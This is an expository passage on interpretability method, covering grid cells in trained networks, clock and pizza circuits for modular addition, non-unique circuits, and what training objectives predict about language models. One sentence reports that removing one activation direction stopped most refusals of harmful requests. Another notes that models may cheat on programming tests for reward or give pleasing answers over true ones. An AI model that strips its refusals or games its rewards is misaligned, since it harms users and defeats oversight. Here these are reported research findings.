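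Several groups thought they had found stronger evidence than this argument from function when they trained artificial networks to do path integration and grid cells appeared. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues) reported this result for networks whose units, like neurons, cannot have negative activity. If the task reliably produces grid cells, it seems to explain why brains have them.

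Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) by training more than 11,000 networks with different designs. Their method favored finding grid cells, because they concentrated on designs close to those that had already worked and counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored highly enough. Most of the networks learned to track position, but few developed anything like a grid.

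Whether grids appeared depended on the output that researchers trained the network to produce. Training a network to report its position as a pair of coordinates was not enough, nor was training it to report position through a set of units that each become active near one place. Grids appeared only when training also required each output unit to be suppressed in a ring around its preferred place, and then only with particular settings. The size chosen for these patterns determined the spacing of the grid, and networks developed only one module, whereas a rat has several. The output units were supposed to resemble *place cells*, which fire at particular places, but real place cells have no suppressed ring. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the output units varied sizes and several preferred places each, as real place cells have, the networks tracked position as well as before, but the grids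 disappeared.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that their theory had always specified which networks should develop grids, and that grids appear in exactly those networks. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that this missed their point, because the theory describes patterns in the required output, and a network trained on the same output can develop grids without receiving any information about movement. They also found that many networks inside the predicted range had no grids, and that two runs that differed only in their random starting values could give opposite results.

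In a 2026 review of the dispute, Dorrell and Whittington say they think sensitivity to settings is not a fatal problem, since a brain could use the right ones. They take the unrealistic output more seriously, but they defend a version of the original idea. They argue that if an animal needed only an efficient code for position, the best solution would be place cells, or cells that fire at several scattered places. Some theories of efficient coding produce hexagonal grids, but the lattices are rotated relative to one another, unlike those in a real module. Adding path integration aligns them. Several modules appear only if the theory also allows the rest of the brain to read combinations of cells flexibly enough. By this stage the critics partly agreed. Schaeffer and another group of colleagues had imposed extra requirements of this kind when training networks, and the networks developed several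 modules.

This seems the best reading of the evidence, and it makes path integration one part of the specification. An experiment in mice also supports the link between grid cells and path integration. Removing a type of receptor from the relevant part of the brain disrupted grid cells but spared other cells that respond to place, and the mice became worse at path integration.

Dorrell and Whittington describe studies in which standard trained networks of this kind still tracked position without their grid cells, using other units that respond in parallel bands across the room. The units that resembled the brain's were therefore not performing the task that the networks shared with the brain. Newer models are still sensitive to design. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), grid cells appeared whatever the random starting values, but one change to the set-up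 reduced their number from 58 to 3.

### Rules of inference for interpretability

In 2026 Hu and colleagues used the history of neuroscience to propose rules for people who study artificial networks. They think a claim about a mechanism has to answer five questions:

1. Is the chosen unit of explanation, such as a neuron or a circuit, the right one for this behaviour?
2. Does the system use the information that researchers can find in the unit?
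3. What does the unit do, beyond making a difference?
4. How do the units depend on one another?
5. What stays the same when the task, the training or the individual system changes?

Underneath all five is a warning that the answers may depend on how one takes the measurements.

Researchers can tell what category of object a person is looking at from activity in many parts of the human visual system, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how the person will classify the object.

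Zebra finches illustrate the third question. As described earlier, silencing a certain region immediately stops a finch from singing properly, but birds with permanent damage there recover. The immediate effect could mean that the region controls the song, or that it only supplies a steady input that the song circuit depends on. If the region controls the song, the song should stay impaired after permanent damage, but if it only supplies background input, the rest of the circuit could adjust. Hu and colleagues accept the second kind of account, in which sudden silencing disturbs the circuits further along. Recovery alone does not quite prove it, because another region might have taken over control of the song. A researcher could check by silencing other regions in the recovered birds.

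The mouse example concerns the fourth question, how parts work together once each has a plausible role. A mouse must wait before making a movement, and during the delay, activity in a motor area on each side of its brain predicts which movement it will make. Each side might maintain the plan for that movement by itself, the two might keep separate copies, or each might depend on the other.

Researchers briefly silenced one side of a brain area. This disrupted its activity, which soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. So either side can hold the plan, and connections between them allow one to restore the other. Silencing only one side might have made that side seem unimportant, while silencing only both together would have shown that the area matters without revealing that it contains a backup.

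The second and third rules would have helped in the grid cell dispute, because anyone who followed them would have removed the grid cells from a trained network before concluding that they were there for path integration. But none of the five questions is about why a computation suits its task. Hu and colleagues tell researchers to state what operation they think a part performs and then test it, but don't explain how to arrive at a good guess. For the owl's brainstem, the guess came from knowing that a sound reaches one ear before the other.

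## Whether behaviour and interventions fix one mechanism

In a rat or a finch, it is hard to tell whether a dispute about mechanism persists because the data are poor or because no data could settle it. Small trained networks make it easier to separate the two. Researchers often study networks that have learned *modular addition*, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. They know the function fully, and they can test the network on every possible sum and inspect every part of it. The 'identifiability' question, whether all this evidence singles out one explanation, remains open.

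### Addition by angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113). The network had one layer of attention heads followed by 512 neurons, and it was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got these right but did badly on the rest, so it had apparently memorised the training sums. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*.

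Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights and activations how the trained network adds. It treats each number as an angle. A smaller case, 3 + 4 modulo 5, shows the steps:

1. Divide a circle into five parts of 72°, so that 3 becomes 216° and 4 becomes 288°. Record the cosine and sine of each angle, which are (−0.81, −0.59) for 3 and (0.31, −0.95) for 4.
2. Find the cosine and sine of the combined angle from these four numbers, using cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. The result is (−0.81, 0.59).
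3. Give every possible answer *c* the score cos(2π(a + b − c)/5), and choose the highest.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The winner is 2, which is correct, because 7 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

The margin shrinks as the circle holds more numbers. With 113, the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The trained network mainly used five circles, which space the numbers differently. Consecutive numbers are 14/113 of a full turn apart on one circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 apart on the others. An answer close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. If the five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

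The evidence for this account is unusually good. A weighted sum of five such cosines explains 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, and when they removed all the others, it did slightly better than before. So the network depends on those circles, but exactly how it combines the two angles in step 2 is harder to establish.

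The circles may follow from the specification. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) argues that if a network has fully learned that the order and grouping of the numbers don't matter, its representations of the numbers must form a closed loop. So two of the rules Marr gave for the cash register seem to determine part of how a network computes, even though they did not determine what the register computes. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a very different kind of network, an image generator that learned to add pictures of numbers, also came to use periodic features and trigonometric identities.

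### The clock and the pizza

Step 2 requires multiplying one number's cosine or sine by the other's. Attention heads can approximate this multiplication, because how much a head carries from each position depends on what is there. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared networks with ordinary attention to networks in which every head carries the same amount from every position. Both kinds learned to add modulo 59 perfectly.

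Zhong and colleagues call the method described above the *clock*. The networks with fixed attention seemed to use another method, the *pizza*. It also puts the numbers on circles, but then it simply averages the two points. The midpoint lies inside the circle, and the line through it and the centre identifies the sum. On one circle, the score for answer *c* is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

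where *w* is the angle that separates consecutive numbers. The second factor is the clock's score. The first is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which gets smaller as the two points move apart. Three sums that equal 2 modulo 5 show the difference:

| Sum | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 4 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.31 |

Both methods choose 2 every time, because the extra factor shrinks every answer's score equally. The answers to all 3,481 possible sums would therefore not show which method the networks use.

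The scores behind the answers do differ between the two kinds of network. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the gap between the two numbers affects the score of the correct answer, on a scale from 0, if only the gap matters, to 1, if it makes no difference. The typical pizza network scored 0.17 and the typical clock network 0.85. Their other test measures how similarly the output responds to small changes in the network's internal representations of the first and second numbers. The pizza network only averages the two representations, so it should respond to both in the same way. The similarity was 99 per cent in the pizza network and 33 per cent in the clock network.

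Damaging the two networks also showed the difference between them, as it did with the decimal and binary cash registers. With only one circle left, the pizza network got 33 per cent of sums right and failed completely at certain gaps between the two numbers. The gap made no difference to the clock network's accuracy. The pizza method fails on a circle when the two numbers are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 on a clock face, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The intact pizza network gets these sums right because it has other circles on which the same numbers are not opposite.

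When Zhong and colleagues gradually adjusted attention from fixed to ordinary, networks switched rather sharply from the pizza method to the clock method, and wider networks switched later. So width, a design choice unrelated to the task, influenced which method a network seemed to learn. By a strict criterion, only about a third of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles at all.

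### One algorithm or two?

Two later papers, by largely the same group, argue that the clock and the pizza are more alike than they look. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders, as in the earlier grid-cell example of a corridor with 15 positions.

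A prime number such as 59 can't be divided up like this, but an approximate version still works. Each circle narrows the answer to a neighbourhood of numbers close together on that circle, and only the right answer is near the middle of every neighbourhood. McCracken and colleagues don't specify whether a network finds each neighbourhood by adding angles or by averaging points.

McCracken and colleagues' description is abstract, but it makes a testable prediction. The number of circles a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their theorem, for a modulus of 113, four randomly chosen circles give at least an even chance that the right answer outscores every other answer by more than a tenth of the top score. For a modulus of 10,000, eight circles give the same guarantee. They counted the circles in trained networks of several kinds, for both prime and composite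 moduli, and found that the number grew as predicted.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenge the evidence for the clock. They examined the clock network that Zhong's group had published and found that the signals reaching a group of neurons with the same frequency formed the pizza's filled disc, not the clock's circle. They also compared 703 trained models and found that neither of Zhong's tests always separates networks with ordinary attention from those with fixed attention. They conclude that a pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

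This evidence makes it hard to maintain that there are two separate kinds of network, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still found a strong statistical difference between the two designs on the test of internal representations. Both sets of results fit a range from pizza to something more clock-like, and Zhong and colleagues had already suggested that hybrids exist. Whether the two ends count as one algorithm depends on how much detail an algorithm includes. The decimal and binary cash registers likewise share an algorithm if "add digit by digit and carry" is enough detail, but not if the algorithm includes which digits are used. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) uses this same task to make the general point that many different circuits can carry out one algorithm.

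### Too many explanations

The dispute over modular addition involved two or three candidate explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, wanted to count all the explanations that pass the usual tests, so they chose a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two layers of three neurons each between its inputs and its output, and it computed *exclusive or*, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1, and output 1 if either is true.

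Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit allowed an average of about 536 consistent ways to assign logical operations to its neurons, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that matched them. They found 159 that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm.

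When the networks' layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one explanation.

The problem is somewhat smaller than these numbers suggest. Two binary inputs have only four combinations, so the tests are easy to pass, and a network with more neurons than it needs can contain many circuits. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network to compute up to four functions at once. But they also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so having many possible inputs does not by itself solve the problem.

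They suggest that researchers may not need a unique explanation if the one they have lets them predict and control the network. This seems right as long as the rival explanations predict the same results for whatever the researcher intends to do. The clock and pizza explanations predict the same answers, but they predict different results for a network with one circle left.

Causal abstraction uses a translation to match a network's states to an algorithm's variables. Early work restricted this translation to single neurons or to rotations of the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without such restrictions, one can match practically any network to any algorithm for the task it performs. The main conditions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input and could still lead to any output.

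If any rule is allowed for translating a system's states into those of a proposed mechanism, the translation can perform the computation itself. For example, a cash register might store a list of goods and never keep a running total. The translation can produce a running total by adding up the prices. If someone changes that total, the translation can convert it back into a different list that produces the matching bill. The register will then seem to pass a test for a running total that it does not have.

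Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice too. Using the sentences about John and Mary, they compared language models with an algorithm that checks the order in which the names occur. With a flexible enough translation, untrained models with random weights matched the algorithm on 100 per cent of the test cases. When only rotations and similar linear maps were allowed, a 410-million-parameter model came close to a perfect match only once it was fully trained, and the match improved roughly as the model got better at the task.

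This makes the restricted test informative, but the test assumes that networks store information in a form that a rotation can find. There is good evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled rule for how flexible the translation should be. A sensible precaution is to try the same translation on an untrained network. If it works as well there, the match is not evidence of what training produced.

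### Several circuits in one language model

Real language models can also have more than one circuit for a task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that could choose the right name in the John and Mary sentences with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits in their main example have 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of more than 32,000, and share 96. Both chose the right name in every sentence.

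Chen and colleagues went on to find 20 good circuits, and the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit with just three connections, none of which was essential, because they could remove any one and still find another good circuit. They conclude that researchers should stop describing a circuit they discover as *the* mechanism for a task.

They also think that several mechanisms support the task during normal operation, which is a stronger claim than that backup heads take over after damage. Their own results give some reason to doubt this. The second circuit can do the task with the rest of the model switched off. But when they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, the model chose the right name 46 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Perhaps the second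 circuit depends heavily on the 96 connections it shares with the first, or the thousands of other remaining connections interfere with it. The experiment shows that at least two circuits can each do the task, but not that the intact model uses both.

### What it costs to be sure

If many circuits can pass a test, it may be better to make claims that do not require a unique circuit. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows which claims about mechanism a finite experiment can establish, and how many interventions that takes.

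A claim such as "at most two attention heads carry the answer" is true of some possible mechanisms and false of others. For each mechanism that would make it false, one can calculate how strongly an average intervention would favour the real mechanism over that one. The measure is the expected natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two give to the result. D* is this figure for the false alternative that is hardest to rule out, when the experimenter chooses the best mix of interventions. It acts as a distance to the nearest mechanism that would falsify the claim. If α is the risk of asserting a false claim that one will accept, then any procedure that is sure to confirm the true claim in the end needs on average at least

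log(1/α) ÷ D*

interventions. For α = 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3, so if D* is 0.01, the minimum is about 300.

When D* is zero, no number of trials can distinguish the two mechanisms. He and colleagues constructed two small systems, one with feedback loops and one without, that respond identically to every input at a certain delay, so observing inputs and outputs at that delay cannot tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct system after about 17 trials.

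For language models, the most common kind of claim concerns a threshold. Suppose the claim is that an interchange intervention on certain heads, with a source sentence that has a different right answer, changes the model's answer to match for more than 90 per cent of sentences. The minimum cost then depends on the true rate:

| True success rate | D* | Minimum average number of interventions at α = 0.05 |
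|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.071 | 42 |
| 94% | 0.010 | 293 |
| 91% | 0.0006 | about 5,200 |

The claim is true in every row, but establishing it takes over a hundred times as much data in the last row as in the first. Researchers who test a fixed number of sentences may not notice that they are near the threshold. He and colleagues tested claims that were false by half a percentage point on six GPT-2 models. Relying on the raw success rate over 100 prompts led to accepting the false claim 38 per cent of the time, and even 2,000 prompts did so 16 per cent of the time. Such errors are expected, because heads that succeed on 89.5 per cent of sentences will get more than 90 out of 100 right over a third of the time by luck. A procedure that kept collecting data until the evidence was strong enough made no such mistake in 3,600 trials.

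The ten training runs that He and colleagues examined are the clearest evidence that a language model's behaviour does not determine its mechanism. Each run trained Pythia-160m, a small language model, and the runs differed only in random seed. By the end, all ten models were between 91 and 99 per cent accurate on the John and Mary task. By the 90 per cent standard, two models needed only one head to carry the answer, four needed two, and three needed three. In the remaining model no pair was enough, and the smallest set the search found had five heads.

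The number can also change during training without visibly affecting accuracy. In the run studied most closely, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 per cent from step 20,000 onwards. Over the same period, the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93 per cent to 29 per cent.

They then tried the method on seven larger models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters, for which nobody had a table of correct answers. Before each test, they wrote down the claim and a predicted range for the number of interventions needed to certify it. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each, and the number fell within the predicted range 89 per cent of the time. They also certified that removing one direction from the activations of five models stopped most refusals of harmful requests. Refusal rates fell from 65–91 per cent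 to at most 1.4 per cent.

This lets mechanists make some claims about the inside of a language model with a known risk of error, but the claims are modest. A single example can establish that at most two heads are enough, so the claim remains true even if the model has many other circuits. The stronger claim that no smaller set would do takes much more work to establish, because researchers must rule out every smaller set. Excluding all pairs of heads took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. Neither claim describes what the heads compute, and the guarantee covers only the kind of prompt that the researchers sampled.

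### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

If circuits vary this much between training runs, a more abstract description might still apply to all of them, as McCracken and colleagues propose for addition. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, suggest a way to test for this without first guessing the algorithm. They make variants of a model by altering parts that do not affect the task, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. Then they check whether a second model's internal representations resemble those of the variants as closely as the original model's do. The score is near 1 when the two models can't be distinguished this way and near 0 when they easily can.

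They tried this on networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were more than 96 per cent accurate. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting and a counting network averaged only 0.01. In language models doing the John and Mary task, pairs within the GPT-2 family averaged 0.73, pairs within the Pythia family averaged 0.92, and pairs across the two families averaged 0.13. This matches the division earlier researchers found by studying these circuits by hand, although a few pairs from different families scored higher than expected.

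The method still depends on knowing which parts of a model matter for the task. Sun and Toneva identified these parts from published circuits. If a model has many sufficient circuits, choosing a different one might change the scores.

The sorting networks give functionalists some support. The broad description "it sorts the list and checks the result" holds across four algorithms and hundreds of networks, much as the lobster's stomach rhythm stays the same across very different synapse strengths. But the GPT-2 and Pythia model families seem to differ even at this level when they do the same task, which suggests a limit. A broad description also omits some of what mechanists want to know. "It combines several circles" is true of both the clock and the pizza algorithms, but it gives no reason to check the sums in which the two numbers lie on opposite sides of a circle.

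## Whether a language model's function can be stated

The researchers who argued about modular addition disagreed only about how the networks computed it. With a language model, it is also unclear what function the model computes. Its developers know what they trained it to do, and its users know what they want from it, but the finished model may compute something else.

### Objective, learned function and use

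The longest stage of a language model's training has a simple *objective*, which is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the internet. The penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 when *p* is 1/2 and 4.6 when *p* is 1/100.

The *learned function* is the trained network's mapping from any text to a probability for every possible next token. It also covers texts unlike any in the training data, where the training objective did not constrain it. The *use* is whatever someone wants from the model, such as a translation or a working program.

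A language model can predict text well while giving the user false information. It does so when it completes "Humans use only ten per cent of their" with "brain".

The learned function alone can't serve as a specification, because an input-output mapping doesn't determine which outputs are errors. The model's use does provide a standard, but it differs from user to user. Ku and colleagues therefore treat the training objective as the computational level. This seems a reasonable place to start. The weights have their values partly because those values lowered the training penalty, so lowering the penalty is close to a selected effect.

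A language model's training objective may reveal little about how the model processes information. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) reject the common inference that a simple objective means simple processing. They point out that evolution's objectives are about as simple as "stay alive" and "reproduce", yet animals pursue them by defending territory and forming social bonds.

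### What next-word training predicts

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to derive predictions about language models from their training objective, next-word prediction (also called *autoregression*). Like Anderson, McCoy and colleagues started from the problem the system has to solve. They expected some troubles to arise because models are used for tasks other than the one they were trained on, much as biologists have attributed human back pain partly to walking upright on a spine that evolved for four legs.

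Their main argument uses Bayes' theorem. A model looking for the most probable output given its input is in effect maximising

P(input | output) × P(output).

In a task with one right answer, such as decoding a cipher, the first factor alone should determine the answer. But a trained network learns the cipher only imperfectly, so it assigns some probability to wrong answers. Suppose the first factor favours the right answer over a wrong one by 10 to 1. If the wrong answer is a sentence 100 times as common in ordinary text, the two factors together favour it by 10 to 1. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models should behave as if they calculated these two factors, not that they actually do.

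They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's main models, on eleven tasks. To vary the probability of the answer, they took sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the result. These are some of the results for GPT-4, including the counting figures that Ku and colleagues quote:

| Task | What varied | Common or probable | Rare or improbable |
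|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Counting letters | Whether the answer was 30 or 29 | 97% | 17% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Which variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding a cipher | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

The wrong answers were often fluent English. When GPT-4 was asked to decode a sentence in which each letter had been shifted 12 places in the alphabet, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning".

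This result supports starting from the objective. Someone who thought of GPT-4 as a system for counting would have had no reason to expect it to do so much worse with 29 than with 30. The developers had also fixed the objective in advance, so nobody could adjust it to fit the behaviour.

Some of the evidence is weaker than the rest, though. Almost anything that learns from examples will do better at tasks it has seen more often, and Griffiths and colleagues note that people are also sensitive to what they already expect. A model might also have memorised how common words look in a common cipher. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) suggests that GPT-4o, a later model, did this. It decoded ordinary English perfectly when the shift was 3 letters, but got only 80 per cent right at 6 and 68 per cent at 9. Memorised words can't easily explain the whole effect, however, because shuffling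 a sentence leaves its words the same, and accuracy rose with probability across all three sets of sentences.

### What later training changes

Developers now continue training language models after the next-word prediction stage. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Developers also train reasoning models by rewarding them for solving problems, which the models usually do after writing out intermediate steps. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues set this later training aside because they conjectured that next-word prediction, the much longer first stage, matters more.

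There is a mathematical reason to expect the first stage to leave traces. Developers often reward good answers while penalising the model for moving away from its earlier probabilities. The best possible result of that training is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. If a right answer starts out 100 times less probable than a tempting wrong one, its reward has to be higher by more than β × ln 100, or about 4.6β, before the model prefers it. The probability of the text remains as a head start. With a small β, the reward easily overcomes it.

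McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. But the gap between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. For example, o1 was as good at forming acronyms from the second letters of words as from the first, though it used far more tokens for the second letters. Some of the gap returned when the tasks were harder, such as sorting a list in which every word began with *i*.

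They concluded that an analysis has to include every kind of optimisation applied to the model. That must be right, but it makes the theory harder to test. The theory can attribute good performance on rare tasks to o1's reasoning training and poor performance on improbable answers to its next-word training. If the probability effect had vanished, the theory could have explained that too. A better test would compare the same model before and after each stage of training.

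More recently, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested 205 models on counting identical items in a row. The typical model was reliable up to about 50 items and the best up to 627, so most current models would presumably count both 29 and 30 items correctly, but accuracy collapsed past each model's limit. With reasoning on, models used a median of 224 times as many tokens, and the median limit did not change.

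Some of the remaining errors seem to come from text prediction. When models guessed, they often chose round numbers, which are common in text. One leading model counted to 89 when commas separated the items, but only to 19 when section signs (§), which are much rarer, did. Other errors don't fit this explanation. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of 47 wrong answers, and its last digit stayed correct. A bias towards common numbers would not preserve the last digit, so this looks more like a fault in keeping count.

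Later training brings the objective closer to how the model is used, but the two still differ. A rater can prefer a pleasing answer to a true one, and a model that cheats on a programming test may receive full reward. A specification of a current model's function would therefore have to combine several objectives, and nobody has worked out how much each contributes to what the model learned.

### Why a network memorises or generalises

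Small networks with a single objective avoid that complication. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) used them in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* to study *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. They applied rational analysis to the networks' training as well as to their answers.

In one of their three settings, the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the colour of the next. All its training sequences come from a fixed collection of *D* urns. There are two sensible strategies:

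- The *memorising predictor* knows the *D* training urns, works out which of them the balls probably came from, and predicts accordingly.
- The *generalising predictor* assumes that the urn could contain any mixture. It counts the colours so far and adds one to each count.

Suppose there are two training urns, one with 20 per cent red balls and one with 80 per cent. After red, red, blue, the memorising predictor gives odds of 4 to 1 that this is the mostly red urn, so its probability for another red is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The generalising predictor gives (2 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.6. If the balls instead come from a new urn with 60 per cent red, then after 60 red and 40 blue the generalising predictor gives 0.598, while the memorising predictor assigns almost all its probability to the 80 per cent urn and so gives 0.8.

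Networks trained on few urns behaved like the memorising predictor, and those trained on many behaved like the generalising one. Networks trained on an intermediate number generalised at first but memorised after more training.

The objective alone doesn't explain this. Memorising nearly always gives a lower penalty on the training data, so a network that cared only about the penalty would have no reason to generalise. Wurgaft and colleagues added two assumptions about how networks learn. Evidence for the better-fitting strategy builds up more and more slowly during training, and networks start with a preference for simpler strategies. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is then

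η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

Here *N* is the amount of training and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average penalty is than the generalising predictor's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, estimated by compressing the code and data that each needs. This β is unrelated to the one above. The network's prediction should be a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs, with weight 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−η)) on the memorising one.

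To take made-up numbers, let α be 0.5, let γΔL be 0.1, and let the whole complexity term be 10:

| Training steps | Fit term | η | Weight on memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 5 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 22,500 | 15 | 5 | 99.3% |

If more urns doubled the complexity term to 20, the crossover would come four times as late, at 40,000 steps. The theory predicts this kind of disproportionate delay, and the networks mostly showed it, although the last two measured crossovers deviated from the predicted curve.

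The formula has only three adjustable parameters, α, β and γ, and neither fitting nor testing it required looking at the networks' weights. It matched the networks' outputs very closely, including under conditions left out of the fitting. The average rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns, and the average R² was 0.97 when networks learned linear relationships.

The fit is impressive, but it doesn't show which calculation the network performs. A network that contains both predictors and averages them would give the same outputs as one that does a single calculation with intermediate results.

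The analysis also relies on things nobody has for a commercial model. The experimenters chose the collection of tasks, knew the distribution it came from, and needed only two strategies to describe nearly everything the networks did, whereas internet text comes with no list of tasks. Compression gives an independent estimate of complexity, but β, the strength of a network's bias against complexity, is fitted to the network's behaviour. Wider networks memorised more, and the formula accounts for this with a smaller β.

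### From good prediction to beliefs

A statement of what a system must do can sometimes predict what will be inside it. Take a source that endlessly repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who joins partway through doesn't know which of the three positions comes next. For each new digit, the ideal observer updates by

new belief in position *j* ∝ sum over *i* of (old belief in *i*) × (probability that *i* produces this digit and leads to *j*).

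An observer who has seen no digits gives each position a probability of one third, and so expects 0 or 1 with equal probability. A second observer, who has seen 1 and then 0, knows that the next position is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability, and so makes the same prediction. If the next digit is 0 for both, the first observer then expects a 1 with probability two thirds, while the second is certain of it. Someone who had kept only the 50:50 prediction could not have distinguished the two cases.

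So a perfect predictor needs to track more than its next prediction. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for such beliefs in small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They trained the transformers on sources whose hidden states they had designed, then used linear regression to search for the ideal beliefs in the activations that pass from layer to layer.

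For one data source, the theory predicted that the beliefs, plotted as points in a triangle, would form a fractal, and the activations contained a recognisable copy of it. The copy emerged gradually in training and disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input. Another data source has 36 possible beliefs, many of which share a next-token prediction. For this source, the distances between the network's representations matched the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) far better than the distances between predictions (R² = 0.31).

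This is one of the clearest cases of functional reverse engineering with a trained network, because the theory was derived from the task and predicted a shape that researchers would have been unlikely to look for otherwise. But the analysis assumes that the data come from a source with known hidden states and that the network has learned to predict that source nearly perfectly. Regression also can't show that the network uses these beliefs; that would require an intervention.

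Natural language is a harder case because nobody knows its hidden states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls it an open question whether language models have similar structures for things like syntactic role. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) proposes a compromise in which researchers generate natural-looking text that depends on a hidden variable they control, then check whether a model tracks that variable.

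### From competence to a world model

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use what an agent can achieve to prove something about what it must have learned. They define a *world model* as the probability that each action in each situation leads to each possible next situation.

Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. We ask an agent to make the door open either at most *k* times in 100 pulls or more than *k* times, and we observe which goal it pursues. If the true probability is 0.7, a good agent will aim for "more than *k*" when *k* is 69 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 70. We can infer the probability from the value of *k* at which the agent switches. This is only an illustration, but the proof uses similar either-or goals.

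The theorem makes several assumptions. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can observe all of them, it can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions and doesn't choose at random. It must also be competent: for every goal with up to *n* steps, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Then anyone who can query the agent can recover each probability *P* with an error of at most

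√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

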